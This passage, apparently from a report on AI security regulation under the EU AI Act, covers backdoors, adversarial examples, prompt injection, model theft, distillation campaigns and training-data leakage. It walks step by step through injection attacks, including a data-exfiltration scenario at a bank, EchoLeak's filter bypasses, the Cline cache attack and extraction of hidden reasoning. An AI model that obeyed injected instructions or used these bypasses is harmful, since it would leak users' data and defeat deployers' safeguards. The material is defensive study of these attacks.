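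Some methods for detecting hidden behaviours give an investigator a place to look but do not by themselves show that a model is dangerous. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested one such method on a model that writes hostile messages when its input starts with a marker containing the word "deployment". The method turned up several phrases about deployment, but none of them triggered the behaviour.

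Defenders can also watch for a trigger while the model is running. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity and flags signs of the hidden behaviour. Reese and colleagues scored probes on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes averaged 0.998 when the attacker had trained the model to misbehave immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when the misbehaviour could come at any later point in the text.

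### Removing a backdoor

The evidence is mixed on whether more training on clean examples removes a backdoor. Souly and colleagues found that 100 corrective examples cut the success rate of the German trigger in GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%. But they knew which behavior they were correcting, so they could write examples in which the model answered German questions in English. A bank that doesn't know what its agent has learned to do can't write such examples. Microsoft also points to earlier work by Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors.

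Specialised methods do better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that one of them, targeted latent adversarial training, improved backdoor removal in the models tested even when the defender did not know the trigger. Another approach is to find and disable the parts of the model responsible for the backdoor. This is difficult because, as *LLM Forensics* (2026) found, the internal features that detect a trigger do not always control the model's response. Disabling certain other features did suppress the backdoor behaviour in that study.

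Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor without damaging the model's normal performance remains an unsolved problem. If a test fails to trigger the backdoor after treatment, the backdoor may be gone or may only be harder to trigger. A firm with a clean earlier version of the model is therefore usually better off restoring that version.

### What records, signatures and tests can prove

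Provenance records show where a model's data and components came from, and who changed them and when, so a developer can trace suspicious behaviour to its source. Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned documents before the defender inspects the data and the trained model. The defender has this advantage only if they have kept the data. Data can also be poisoned even when its records are accurate. For example, the records may list a popular forum as a source without showing that an attacker wrote 250 of the posts. Graf and colleagues suggest giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, which is possible only if the developer records which pages those are.

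A digital signature on a model file lets the recipient check that the file is the one the signer released. It would reveal that an attacker had replaced the model on a download site, but not that the weights were already poisoned when the developer signed them.

Behavioural tests show only how a model responds to the inputs that testers try. Suppose an auditor knew that a backdoor's trigger was three words from a vocabulary of 50,000. Trying all 125 trillion combinations at a million tests a second would take about four years. In practice, the auditor would not know the trigger's length, or even whether it was a phrase.

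This evidence cannot rule out a backdoor, but a supervisor can still learn a good deal from it. The records can show whether outsiders were able to add to the training data. The signature can show whether the file has changed since its release, and the tests can show whether the model misbehaves under the conditions the testers thought of.

### A hospital with an undocumented model

Suppose a hospital downloads a free model and fine-tunes it on 5,000 past emergency notes to rank arriving patients by urgency. The AI Act classifies emergency triage as a high-risk use. The model's maker published the weights but kept no records of the training data. A nurse notices that the system rated several patients with chest pain as not urgent, and the supervisory authority asks whether someone has poisoned it.

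The hospital can show which notes it used, who could edit them and which file it downloaded. It can also fine-tune a fresh copy of the downloaded model on different notes that it has checked carefully. If the fault disappears, the original notes are the likely cause, and the hospital can check them for tampering or for ordinary mistakes, such as a department that recorded urgency on a different scale. If the fault remains, the cause is probably the downloaded model or the software that the hospital used to train it.

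*You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work showing that fine-tuning can itself trigger misbehavior in a model. The model could pass every test when the hospital downloaded it and start to misbehave only after the hospital had trained it on notes that had nothing wrong with them. The hospital therefore has to test the model both before and after fine-tuning.

Because the hospital has the weights, it or the supervisor could also run a scanner like Microsoft's. A positive result would be a strong reason to stop using the model. The scanner did best on backdoors that produce fixed outputs, which are quite different from one that subtly changes a ranking, so a negative result would be weaker evidence that the model has no backdoor.

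Nobody can verify the original training data, because the maker has no records of it and the download site can at most confirm that the file has not changed since the maker uploaded it. Like the bank with its agent, the hospital is the provider of the system it built, so the supervisor questions the party that knows least about the model's origins. The supervisor may never find out whether the fault was an attack, but it can ask why the hospital chose a model without training data records for this purpose and what protects patients when the ranking is wrong. If a nurse promptly examines everyone the system rates as not urgent, a hidden trigger can do much less harm.

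## Adversarial examples and prompt injection

An attacker without access to a model's training data can still supply its inputs once it is in use. Adversarial examples are inputs designed to cause mistakes, and prompt injection uses inputs to give the model unauthorised instructions.

### How small changes cause large errors

A digital photo is a list of numbers that record the brightness of each colour at each point. Let x be a photo of a stop sign, y the correct label and f the model. The attacker looks for a change to the photo, δ, that solves this problem:

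maximise L(f(x + δ), y) while keeping |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here L measures how wrong the model's answer is, δᵢ is the change to the i-th number in the list, and ε is the limit on the change to any one number. If ε is small enough, people can't see the difference.

A simple model shows why such small changes can be enough. Suppose it multiplies each of a photo's 150,000 numbers, which run from 0 to 1, by a weight of either +0.001 or −0.001, then adds up the results and labels the photo "stop sign" if the total is above zero. The photo scores 1. An attacker changes every number by 0.01, lowering those with positive weights and raising those with negative weights. Each change lowers the total by only 0.00001, but all 150,000 together lower it by 1.5, to −0.5, and the model gives the wrong answer. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the total by about 0.004.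 A model can therefore work well despite dirt or poor light and still fail against an attacker.

An attacker who has a model's weights can calculate which changes to an input raise the model's error, much as training software calculates which changes to the weights lower it. The attacker makes a small change to the input, trims any part that exceeds the limit ε, and repeats. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) note in *The Attacker Moves Second* that such programs, which need little computation, break the defences of image models far more reliably than people can.

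On a real object, the change can be visible as long as nobody finds it suspicious. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, in a pattern calculated to work from different distances and angles. The model classified the sign as a speed limit sign in all the laboratory photos and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. However, the researchers had the model's weights, and they tested only a sign classifier, whereas a complete self-driving car might also check a map.

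Text is harder to attack with an algorithm because words can't be changed by small amounts. According to Nasr and colleagues, one well-known program takes 256,000 queries (500 rounds of 512) to find a 20-token string that misleads a language model. People often do better by trying plausible sentences, which is how most prompt injection works.

### A hostile email in the bank's agent

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user. A customer might tell the bank's refund agent that the fraud department has raised the refund limit to €5,000. The bank at least knows which customer logged in, and the agent should be able to access only that customer's account.

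In indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads while it is working for somebody else. The attacker needs no login and benefits from the victim's access. Suppose the bank adds all emails sent to its complaints address to the agent's document store. A leak could then happen as follows:

1. The attacker emails a complaint about a foreign card fee. One paragraph, worded as a note to staff, asks them to include a "reference image" in any answer about this fee. The web address of the image has gaps for the customer's name and balance.
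2. The bank's software files the email in the store. A virus scanner finds nothing, because the email contains only text.
3. A week later, another customer logs in and asks about the same fee. The retrieval software picks the email as one of the best matches, and the agent looks up the customer's account.
4. The model receives the bank's standing instructions, the question, the account details and the email as one continuous text. It follows the attacker's paragraph and adds the image link to its answer, with the customer's name and balance filled in.
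5. The customer's browser tries to load the image, and in doing so sends the whole web address to the attacker's server.
6. The attacker reads the name and balance in the server's log. The customer sees a correct answer about the fee and perhaps a broken image.

The retrieval software, the account lookup and the browser all worked normally, and only the model behaved in a way its makers would not have wanted. The bank could have prevented the leak without changing the model, for example by keeping strangers' emails out of the store or by blocking images from outside servers.

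The AI assistant of Bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers, had a related weakness. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe a test that their security company, Blue41, carried out for the bank. The testers transferred €0.02 to an account and put instructions in the payment's description. When the account holder asked about recent transactions, the assistant read the description and could deliver a personalised phishing message inside the bank's own app. Anyone who can send a customer money can write a payment description, so the bank cannot simply keep strangers' text away from the assistant.

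### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at the company Aim Security found a flaw much like the one in the card-fee example. It was in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's work emails and files. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, explain how a single email got past three safeguards:

- A filter looked for emails that tried to give Copilot instructions. The researchers worded theirs as a request to the human recipient, and the filter let it through.
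- Another filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers. It recognised the usual way of writing a link but missed a variant that puts the web address at the end of the text.
- The browser loaded images only from approved addresses. One of these belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any web page on request, so the researchers sent the data through that service.

The attack worked when the victim asked Copilot an ordinary question that caused it to retrieve the email, even if the victim had never opened the email or clicked on anything. In the email, the attacker also told Copilot not to mention where the instructions came from. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, about four months after the discovery, and reported no sign that anyone had exploited it.

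Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known use of prompt injection to take data from an AI product in real use, but it was a demonstration by researchers, and Copilot had already had a similar flaw. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an attack, discovered in February 2024, in which an email made Copilot collect data from the victim's inbox and hide it in a link. The victim still had to click the link. EchoLeak removed that step, so even a careful employee had no chance to prevent the leak.

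*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that Microsoft rated the severity of EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5 (high). The same paper describes ShadowLeak, a similar flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that OpenAI fixed in August 2025. In ShadowLeak, the data left from the servers running the agent rather than from the user's browser, so the victim's employer might have found no trace of the leak in its own records. A supervisory authority investigating such a case would need the developer's logs as well as the deployer's.

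Researchers are still finding flaws of this type. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reports an attack on Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's AI company, that used a web page containing encrypted instructions and their key. The instructions were only meaningless characters to the safety filters, but Grok decrypted and followed them. Grok was still leaking data in August 2026, although its developer had known about the flaw since June. In the same week, another hidden input made Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal a password.

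### The attack on Cline

One of the best-documented real attacks of 2026 involved Cline, an open-source AI coding tool. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), its developers set up an agent in December 2025, using Anthropic's model Claude, to sort the problem reports, or "issues", that people file on GitHub, which hosts Cline's code. Anyone with a GitHub account could file an issue, the issue's title went straight into the model's instructions, and the agent could run commands on the machine where it worked. An attacker could therefore use an issue title to instruct the agent to install a program of their choice.

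The agent had no permission to change Cline's code, but it shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the software that published a new version of Cline every night. An attacker who controlled the agent could make GitHub delete the genuine files by filling the cache with more than 10 gigabytes of junk, then put altered files in their place. When the publishing software loaded the altered files, the attacker could steal its tokens, the digital keys it used to publish new versions.

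The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the vulnerability to Cline on 1 January and tried several more times to reach the company. He got no useful reply and published his findings on 9 February in *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026). Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes, but when it replaced its tokens it deleted the wrong one. On 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish an altered version of Cline that also installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on users' computers. The altered version was available for about eight hours. *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. OpenClaw is not malicious, and Cline found no evidence that anyone had taken user data, but the attacker could have used the same token to distribute malware.

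It is not certain that the attacker got in through prompt injection. Khan found signs of cache tampering and calls the issue-sorting agent "the most obvious path", but could not confirm it. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the attack to an injection in the title of a particular issue. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says the attacker "reportedly" exploited prompt injection.

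Other attackers have sought money directly. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) describes an attacker who posted a message in Morse code on the social network X and got two AI agents to transfer cryptocurrency worth roughly $150,000 to $200,000. The OECD's summary is AI-generated, so the case is less well documented than Cline's. In July 2026, *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents send cryptocurrency payments. A month later, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for this purpose.

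### Is prompt injection like SQL injection?

Keeping a user's text separate from the database command prevents SQL injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* argues that there may never be a similar fix for prompt injection. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published the article, by technical director David C, in December 2025.

A database handles commands and data differently, so programmers can enforce a boundary between them. A language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. Filters, special training and labels on untrusted text try to add the distinction afterwards. They can make prompt injection harder but probably can't rule it out. Developers should therefore assume that an attacker will sometimes succeed and limit what the system can do when that happens.

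The claim about databases is correct, but the fix helped only where programmers used it. SQL injection dates from the 1990s, and David C puts the peak of the attacks at around 2010, when many websites used SQL and few of them were protected. David C warns that companies are now building language models into their products in the same way.

The claim about language models is right about the mechanism, but it doesn't show how often attacks will succeed. Developers put special markers around their own instructions and train models to give them priority, so models learn some distinction between instructions and data. Predicting the next token does not prevent a model from learning to ignore every instruction in an email, but nothing guarantees that it will. A database will not run a customer's text as a command if the programmer has passed it separately, whatever the text contains, whereas nobody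 can be sure how a language model will respond to a new text until they try it.

Even a perfect boundary between instructions and data would leave some attacks possible. If a customer asks the agent to do what a letter from their landlord says, the letter is data, but the customer wants the agent to follow the instructions in it. The boundary also would not stop a false refund policy in the document store, because the policy is only data.

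David C cautiously predicts that added defences can't rule out attacks, writing that there is "a good chance" of never fixing the problem properly. This prediction depends on how well defences perform in tests.

The advice to limit the system makes sense even if that prediction proves too pessimistic. David C compares a language model to a "confused deputy", a program that can be tricked into using its access on behalf of someone who has less. Limits on access would have prevented the worst outcomes of EchoLeak and the Cline attack. They would have helped less at Bunq, where the attack needed only the assistant's ordinary ability to show text to a customer. For such cases, David C advises that a language model may be the wrong tool if the remaining risk is too high for the system.

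### Twelve defences against a determined attacker

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, tested 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, which bypass a model's safety limits. The developers of most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates close to zero, but they had usually tested against a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues instead used adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence. In a typical attack, a model writes a hostile text and repeatedly revises it based on how close each version came to working.

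| Type of defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (3 defences) | Adds wording that stresses the user's real request or tells the model to refuse harmful ones | Above 95% against all three |
| Training (3) | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Filters (4) | Use a separate detector to flag hostile text | Above 90% against three, 71% against the other |
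| Secret checks (2) | Run a hidden test that hostile text should disturb | One defence failed in every case; the other failed in 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew how it worked |

Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, let through 2% of the fixed attacks in a standard test but 96% of adaptive attacks. A supervisor who saw only the 2% figure would think the model was almost safe.

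Many of the successful texts looked like routine office messages. One stated that a new company policy required staff to log each calendar change by deleting a certain file. A filter strict enough to block that message would also block many legitimate ones. This helps explain why the filters failed, and why Nasr and colleagues found that combining several didn't solve the problem.

More than 500 people took part in an online competition to break the defences. In a subset of scenarios where the researchers compared the participants with an automated search, the participants as a group succeeded every time, and the search succeeded 69% of the time.

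The researchers had plenty of computing power, refined their texts over many rounds and in some tests could see how confident the filter was, so these figures do not mean that a fraudster's first email to a bank has a 95% chance of working. They also used different tests for different defences, so a supervisor can't use the percentages to rank products. The results are still relevant to a bank because fraudsters, too, can often try again. Nasr and colleagues consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers, but only as one part of a wider defence.

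### Training models to resist, and limiting what they can do

Training against a fixed set of attacks worked poorly in these tests, as it had earlier with image models. Generating new attacks throughout training gave image models real protection, though mainly against the kinds of attack used. AI companies have since reported much lower success rates for attacks. In November 2025, Anthropic said its model Claude Opus 4.5, combined with other safeguards, had cut an adaptive attacker's success rate in a web browser to about 1%, which the company still considered a meaningful risk.

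Khan used the same model when he tested his attack on a copy of Cline's system, and the model followed the injected instruction every time. One likely reason is that Cline's software placed the issue title inside the developers' own instructions, with nothing to show that a stranger had written it. How well a model's training protects it therefore depends partly on the firm that builds the system around it, and a success rate measured in one product may be a poor guide to the rate in another.

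The alternative is to design the system so that a misled model can't do much harm. David C cites a rule from an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. While a model is processing text from someone, it should have no more access than that person has. If the bank's agent followed this rule, it could not look up any accounts while processing a stranger's email, so the leak in the card-fee example would be impossible. The drawback is that the agent could no longer read a customer's emailed complaint and check the account in one step.

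*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, describes a system that divides an AI agent's work between two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a plan, for example to find a bank fee, check the refund policy and pay the customer. The other extracts facts, such as the amount of the fee, from emails and documents, but it can't use any tools. Ordinary software carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of information came from, and blocks any action that breaks the bank's rules. A hostile email can't add a step to the plan because the planning model never receives it.

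This design completed 77% of a standard set of office tasks with its security guarantee in place, compared with 84% for a system without the protection. That is a much better result than any of the 12 defences achieved, but the email could still supply a false amount or a misleading sentence for the agent's answer. The guarantee also depends on someone at the bank writing the right rules.

Attackers can also get around limits on access. Cline's agent had few permissions on GitHub, but the attacker bypassed those limits through a cache that nobody had thought of as a permission. Cline has since decided that any future automation of this kind will have read-only access and no ability to run commands. It has also stopped the software that publishes new versions from using the cache.

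### Does Article 15 cover agents?

The AI Act predates the widespread use of agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the list of vulnerabilities in Article 15(5) does not suit them well. The list covers tampering at particular points, such as the training data, the model or an input. An attacker who hijacks an agent may instead make it carry out a plan over days, or combine steps that each look harmless. The paper's example is a hijacked financial advice agent that keeps offering helpful suggestions while gradually steering the user's choices. A check on any single message might find nothing wrong.

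The wording of the Act supports a good reply to this. The list includes "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", and an agent usually has to read a hostile input before anyone can hijack it. Whether following an instruction counts as a mistake is open to dispute, but the provider's general duty under the article also covers attempts to alter a system's "use", and making a refund agent reveal balances clearly does that.

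Article 9 adds a duty to manage risks throughout a system's life, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The Act's definition of such misuse covers interaction with other AI systems. After EchoLeak and Cline, a provider would find it hard to argue that prompt injection was unforeseeable.

Gardhouse and colleagues describe Article 15 as broad enough to cover many kinds of manipulation and agree that the duty to manage risks fills part of the gap. Their remaining objections are mostly practical. Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. The deployer often decides which tools an agent can use, yet its main duty here is to follow the provider's instructions. The provider may not know enough about the underlying model. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026)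 makes a similar point about firms that build high-risk systems on another company's model and depend on that company for much of their evidence of compliance.

The reply is more convincing on whether the law applies to hijacked agents, but the criticism is stronger as a warning about how firms will use the list. A provider could test its training data, its model and a set of hostile inputs one at a time, and never check what the agent does over a long series of actions. In the Cline case, such tests might have caught the hostile issue title but would probably have missed the shared cache.

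The dispute also matters only for high-risk systems. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that agents do not necessarily fall into that category. The bank's refund agent does not, even though a single email could make it leak customers' balances.

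## Model theft and leakage of training data

In the card-fee leak, the attacker took a balance that the bank's agent had just looked up. Other confidentiality attacks target the model itself or its training data. A rival that wants the bank's credit-scoring model could break into the bank's network, reach the machine that stores the model's weights, and copy them exactly. It could instead apply for thousands of loans under false names and train its own model on the bank's answers, which requires only accounts and patience but produces an approximation. An attacker interested in a particular customer could query the model to learn whether that customer's records were in the training data, and perhaps what they contained.

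### Copying the weights

A thief can use stolen model weights almost immediately. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the US research organisation RAND (2024), lists only two other things the thief needs, which are the model's architecture and computing power to run it. The thief might infer the architecture, meaning how the model's parts fit together, from the weights. The computing power costs less than half a US cent per thousand tokens, whereas training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The thief also escapes the developer's monitoring.

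The sheer size of the file helps the defender. Take a model with one trillion weights, also called parameters, each stored in two bytes:

1,000,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 2 terabytes

Copying 2 terabytes of model weights takes about 23 days at 1 megabyte a second, but under six hours at 100 megabytes a second. A developer can therefore slow a theft by weeks by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. The limit need not affect customers, because an answer of 1,000 tokens takes up only about 4 kilobytes, so 1 megabyte a second is enough for about 250 such answers a second. Anthropic announced limits of this kind in May 2025, along with other new protections for its weights.

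The extra time helps only if somebody is monitoring the traffic. A thief who uses a tenth of the permitted speed is harder to spot but needs about 231 days, and by then the model may be out of date. Many models still work reasonably well at half a byte per weight, so a thief can also shrink the file to 500 gigabytes and copy it in under six days at the full permitted speed. A network limit also doesn't stop an employee from copying the weights to a 2-terabyte drive. In *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that researchers at some laboratories still keep weights on their laptops, but expects this to become rarer.

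Limits on the speed of outgoing data protect small models much less than large ones. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes and can be copied out in under four hours at 1 megabyte a second. A traditional credit-scoring model may be a few megabytes, which takes seconds. When a firm says it limits outgoing data, a supervisor should ask for the file size and the speed limit, then divide the size by the speed to find how long a theft would take.

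### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights. Most are conventional, such as stealing passwords, bribing employees and breaking into buildings. Only five are specific to AI, and the experts agreed that nobody knew how feasible those were. They also agreed that insiders are a serious risk. RAND defined five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker that a system at that level should be able to stop.

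| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person for several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders | Ten people for several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people for a year, up to $10 million |
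| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people for years, up to $1 billion |

Security specialists now use these levels as shorthand, often writing "SL3" or "SL5". The levels give companies and officials a common way to talk about attackers, but it is hard to verify that a firm meets one. A firm can show that it has encrypted its weights, but it can hardly show that a thousand people with a billion dollars would fail to get them. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, first published in 2026, therefore calls for a system that "could plausibly thwart" such an operation.

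Laboratories seldom say publicly which RAND level they have reached, so the FAR.AI speaker had to give a personal estimate. They more often describe the attackers they aim to defend against. Anthropic's 2025 security standard was aimed at criminals and other non-state groups, but not at states that specifically target the company, so its target was roughly level 3. Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework used RAND's levels to recommend how well to protect models with particular dangerous abilities. A supervisor would still have to find out whether the company meets the recommended level.

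If intruders enter a laboratory's business systems through a supplier's software and read the staff's internal messages but never reach the weights, that is only weak evidence that the weights are safe, because the intrusion did not test the defences around them. Internal messages can be valuable too. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels to the know-how behind AI systems, which is spread across documents, code and people's heads. Someone can pass on some of it in a short conversation, so a limit on outgoing data offers little protection.

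### Imitating a model through its answers

An attacker who cannot reach the weights may still be able to work them out. This is called model extraction, and it is easy when the model is simple. Suppose the bank's credit score is a weighted sum of 20 figures about the applicant:

score = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₂₀x₂₀

The 20 weights and the constant b make 21 unknown numbers. If the bank shows applicants their exact scores, an attacker can submit one application, then 20 more that each change one figure, a different one each time, and calculate every weight from the differences. If the bank shows only "approved" or "refused", the attacker needs many more applications.

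Nobody can work out all the weights of a large language model this way, because it has too many weights in too many layers, but parts of the model may be recoverable. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered the final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20 in queries. The attack relied on detailed information about the models' word probabilities, which developers can withhold.

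In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a strong "teacher" model and trains a "student" model to give similar answers, without trying to recover the teacher's weights. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Copying a competitor's model this way takes a great many answers. It also takes a base model, computing power and skilled staff for training, which someone who stole the weights would not need. The most useful answers include the reasoning that the teacher writes out before its conclusion, because the student can then learn the method as well as the result, so some developers show customers only a summary of the reasoning.

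### The distillation campaigns of 2026

In a February 2026 memo to a US House committee, reported by CNN, OpenAI accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of distilling its models. Later that month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, a model Anthropic does not sell in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, described further campaigns by seven laboratories.

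| Company | Exchanges disclosed in February | Exchanges disclosed in September |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million, May to July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No figure; allegedly ran a service reselling access to US models |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days in June and July |
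| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days in March and April |
| SenseTime | Not named | No figure; allegedly bought transcripts from resellers |

In between, according to Lawfare, Anthropic told US lawmakers that operators linked to Alibaba had conducted 28.8 million exchanges from 22 April to 5 June. That period overlaps with the one in the table, so the two figures should not be added.

If each of Alibaba's exchanges produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be about 300 billion, more than Souly and colleagues used to train their largest model from scratch. No single account had to stand out, because the campaign spread its requests, nearly 3 million a day at its peak, across more than 3,500 accounts. A busy business customer could easily match the resulting rate of about 860 requests a day per account, or one every 100 seconds. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts,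 such as shared payment methods and thousands of near-identical requests.

Some of the laboratories also found a way to extract Claude's hidden reasoning. Claude returned a coded reference to its full reasoning so that a later request could continue from it. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into text. Another laboratory tried more than 12,000 requests, each with a different trick, and built a larger campaign on the few that worked.

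The September disclosure also describes a leak of customers' data. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude without telling those customers, with Moonshot forwarding almost 300,000 in ten days. Xiaomi replayed saved conversations that included names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of people. Many of these conversations had come through services popular in the United States and Europe. A European data protection authority could take an interest in the leak even if it had no view on whether companies may copy each other's models.

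The US government has backed the accusations. A White House memorandum of 23 April described the copying as "deliberate, industrial-scale", according to a critical commentary from Fudan University. SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI of copying Anthropic’s leading frontier* (2026) reports that in July the White House science adviser accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, to build Kimi K3. In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) named six companies, including StepFun, which Anthropic had not named. It called distillation the core of their development strategy.

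Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. It says DeepSeek's copying took place between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of copied models includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in late September 2025. The advisory also repeats the claim about Fable and Kimi K3, whereas Anthropic's account of Moonshot's campaign mainly concerns Opus models. The only attempt to copy Fable that Anthropic describes was by Zhipu, which gave up and moved to models with weaker safeguards.

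The accused companies have said little. In June, Chen and Zhang (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Alibaba had not answered a request for comment from the Chinese newspaper Global Times. The companies still had not responded by 20 July, Сизов (2026) reported in a Ukrainian news article, *Китайці стверджують, що не крали іноземні ШІ технології*. The expert Chen and Zhang quoted against the claims, Tian Feng, used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused three months after their article.

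The Chinese government has answered in their place. After the accusation about Kimi K3, China's Ministry of Commerce denied that Chinese companies had distilled US models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*). In its September reply, quoted in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry called the accusations groundless, said that some US companies had themselves disclosed distilling Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures.

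Distillation is common, but that does not answer the allegation of false identities and stolen payment cards. Anthropic can count the traffic on its own servers, so its totals are probably about right. However, outsiders cannot check how it linked accounts to particular companies, and it has a commercial interest in the outcome. It is even less certain how much the copying helped. DW quotes Giulia Neaher, an analyst at the US think tank Stimson Center, who credits much of Kimi's success to talent, infrastructure and resources.

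The US agencies recommend that developers watch for suspicious accounts, share information and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. Altering answers could hurt honest customers. A bank's AI agent that sends thousands of similar questions a day might look like a copier, and the bank would have no way of knowing that its answers had become worse. A supervisor could reasonably ask a developer how often it alters honest customers' answers by mistake and whether it ever tells them.

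### Recovering training data

In membership inference, an attacker already has a record and wants to know whether the model was trained on it. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, anyone who learns that a neighbour's record was in the data also learns the neighbour's diagnosis. The attack works because models usually predict text from their training data a little better than similar text from elsewhere. The attacker measures this difference, which is easiest when the model's output includes confidence scores.

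Average accuracy can be a misleading measure of an attack that infers which records were in a model's training data. Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidate records were in the training data, and the attack flags half of those and 1% of the rest. It flags 50 records correctly and 99 wrongly, so about two-thirds of its flags are wrong. If it flags only 0.1% of the rest, it makes about 10 mistakes, and only about one-sixth of its flags are wrong. A supervisor should therefore ask for the rate of false alarms.

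In model inversion, an attacker tries to reconstruct what the training data looked like. With a face recognition model, the attacker can start from a random image and keep adjusting it until the model identifies it as a particular person with high confidence. The result is usually a likeness rather than an actual photo from the training set. The method resembles the search for an adversarial example and is much faster with access to the weights. An attacker who knows most of a customer's record can also try every possible value for the missing entry and see which one the model fits best.

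Language models can also repeat passages they have memorised, especially ones that occurred many times in the training data. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. After a while it began producing other text, some of it copied word for word from its training data, including people's contact details. The researchers collected more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages for about $200, without access to the model's weights or prior knowledge of the passages. The bank should therefore remove duplicates, names and account numbers from past complaints before it fine-tunes the agent on them.

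It is harder to remove data after training. Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, examine methods that try to make a model forget particular data without training it again from the start. Ideally, the result would be indistinguishable from a model that never saw the data. Let P be the probability of some result from a model retrained without the data, and Q the probability of the same result after unlearning. The definition requires, for every possible result:

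Q ≤ e^ε × P + δ and P ≤ e^ε × Q + δ

If ε and δ are both zero, the forgetting is exact. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, the probabilities can differ by a factor of at most about 1.11. For example, if a retrained model would guess a customer's phone number 1% of the time, the unlearned model would give it at most about 1.11% of the time.

Nobody can check this directly for a large model, since that would mean comparing the full range of models each procedure could produce. Researchers instead test whether attacks such as membership inference fail. Marino and colleagues also warn that unlearning can itself leak data. Removing some records may expose others, and a model that has become suspiciously bad at one record may reveal that the record was once in its training data.

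### The security duty in Article 55

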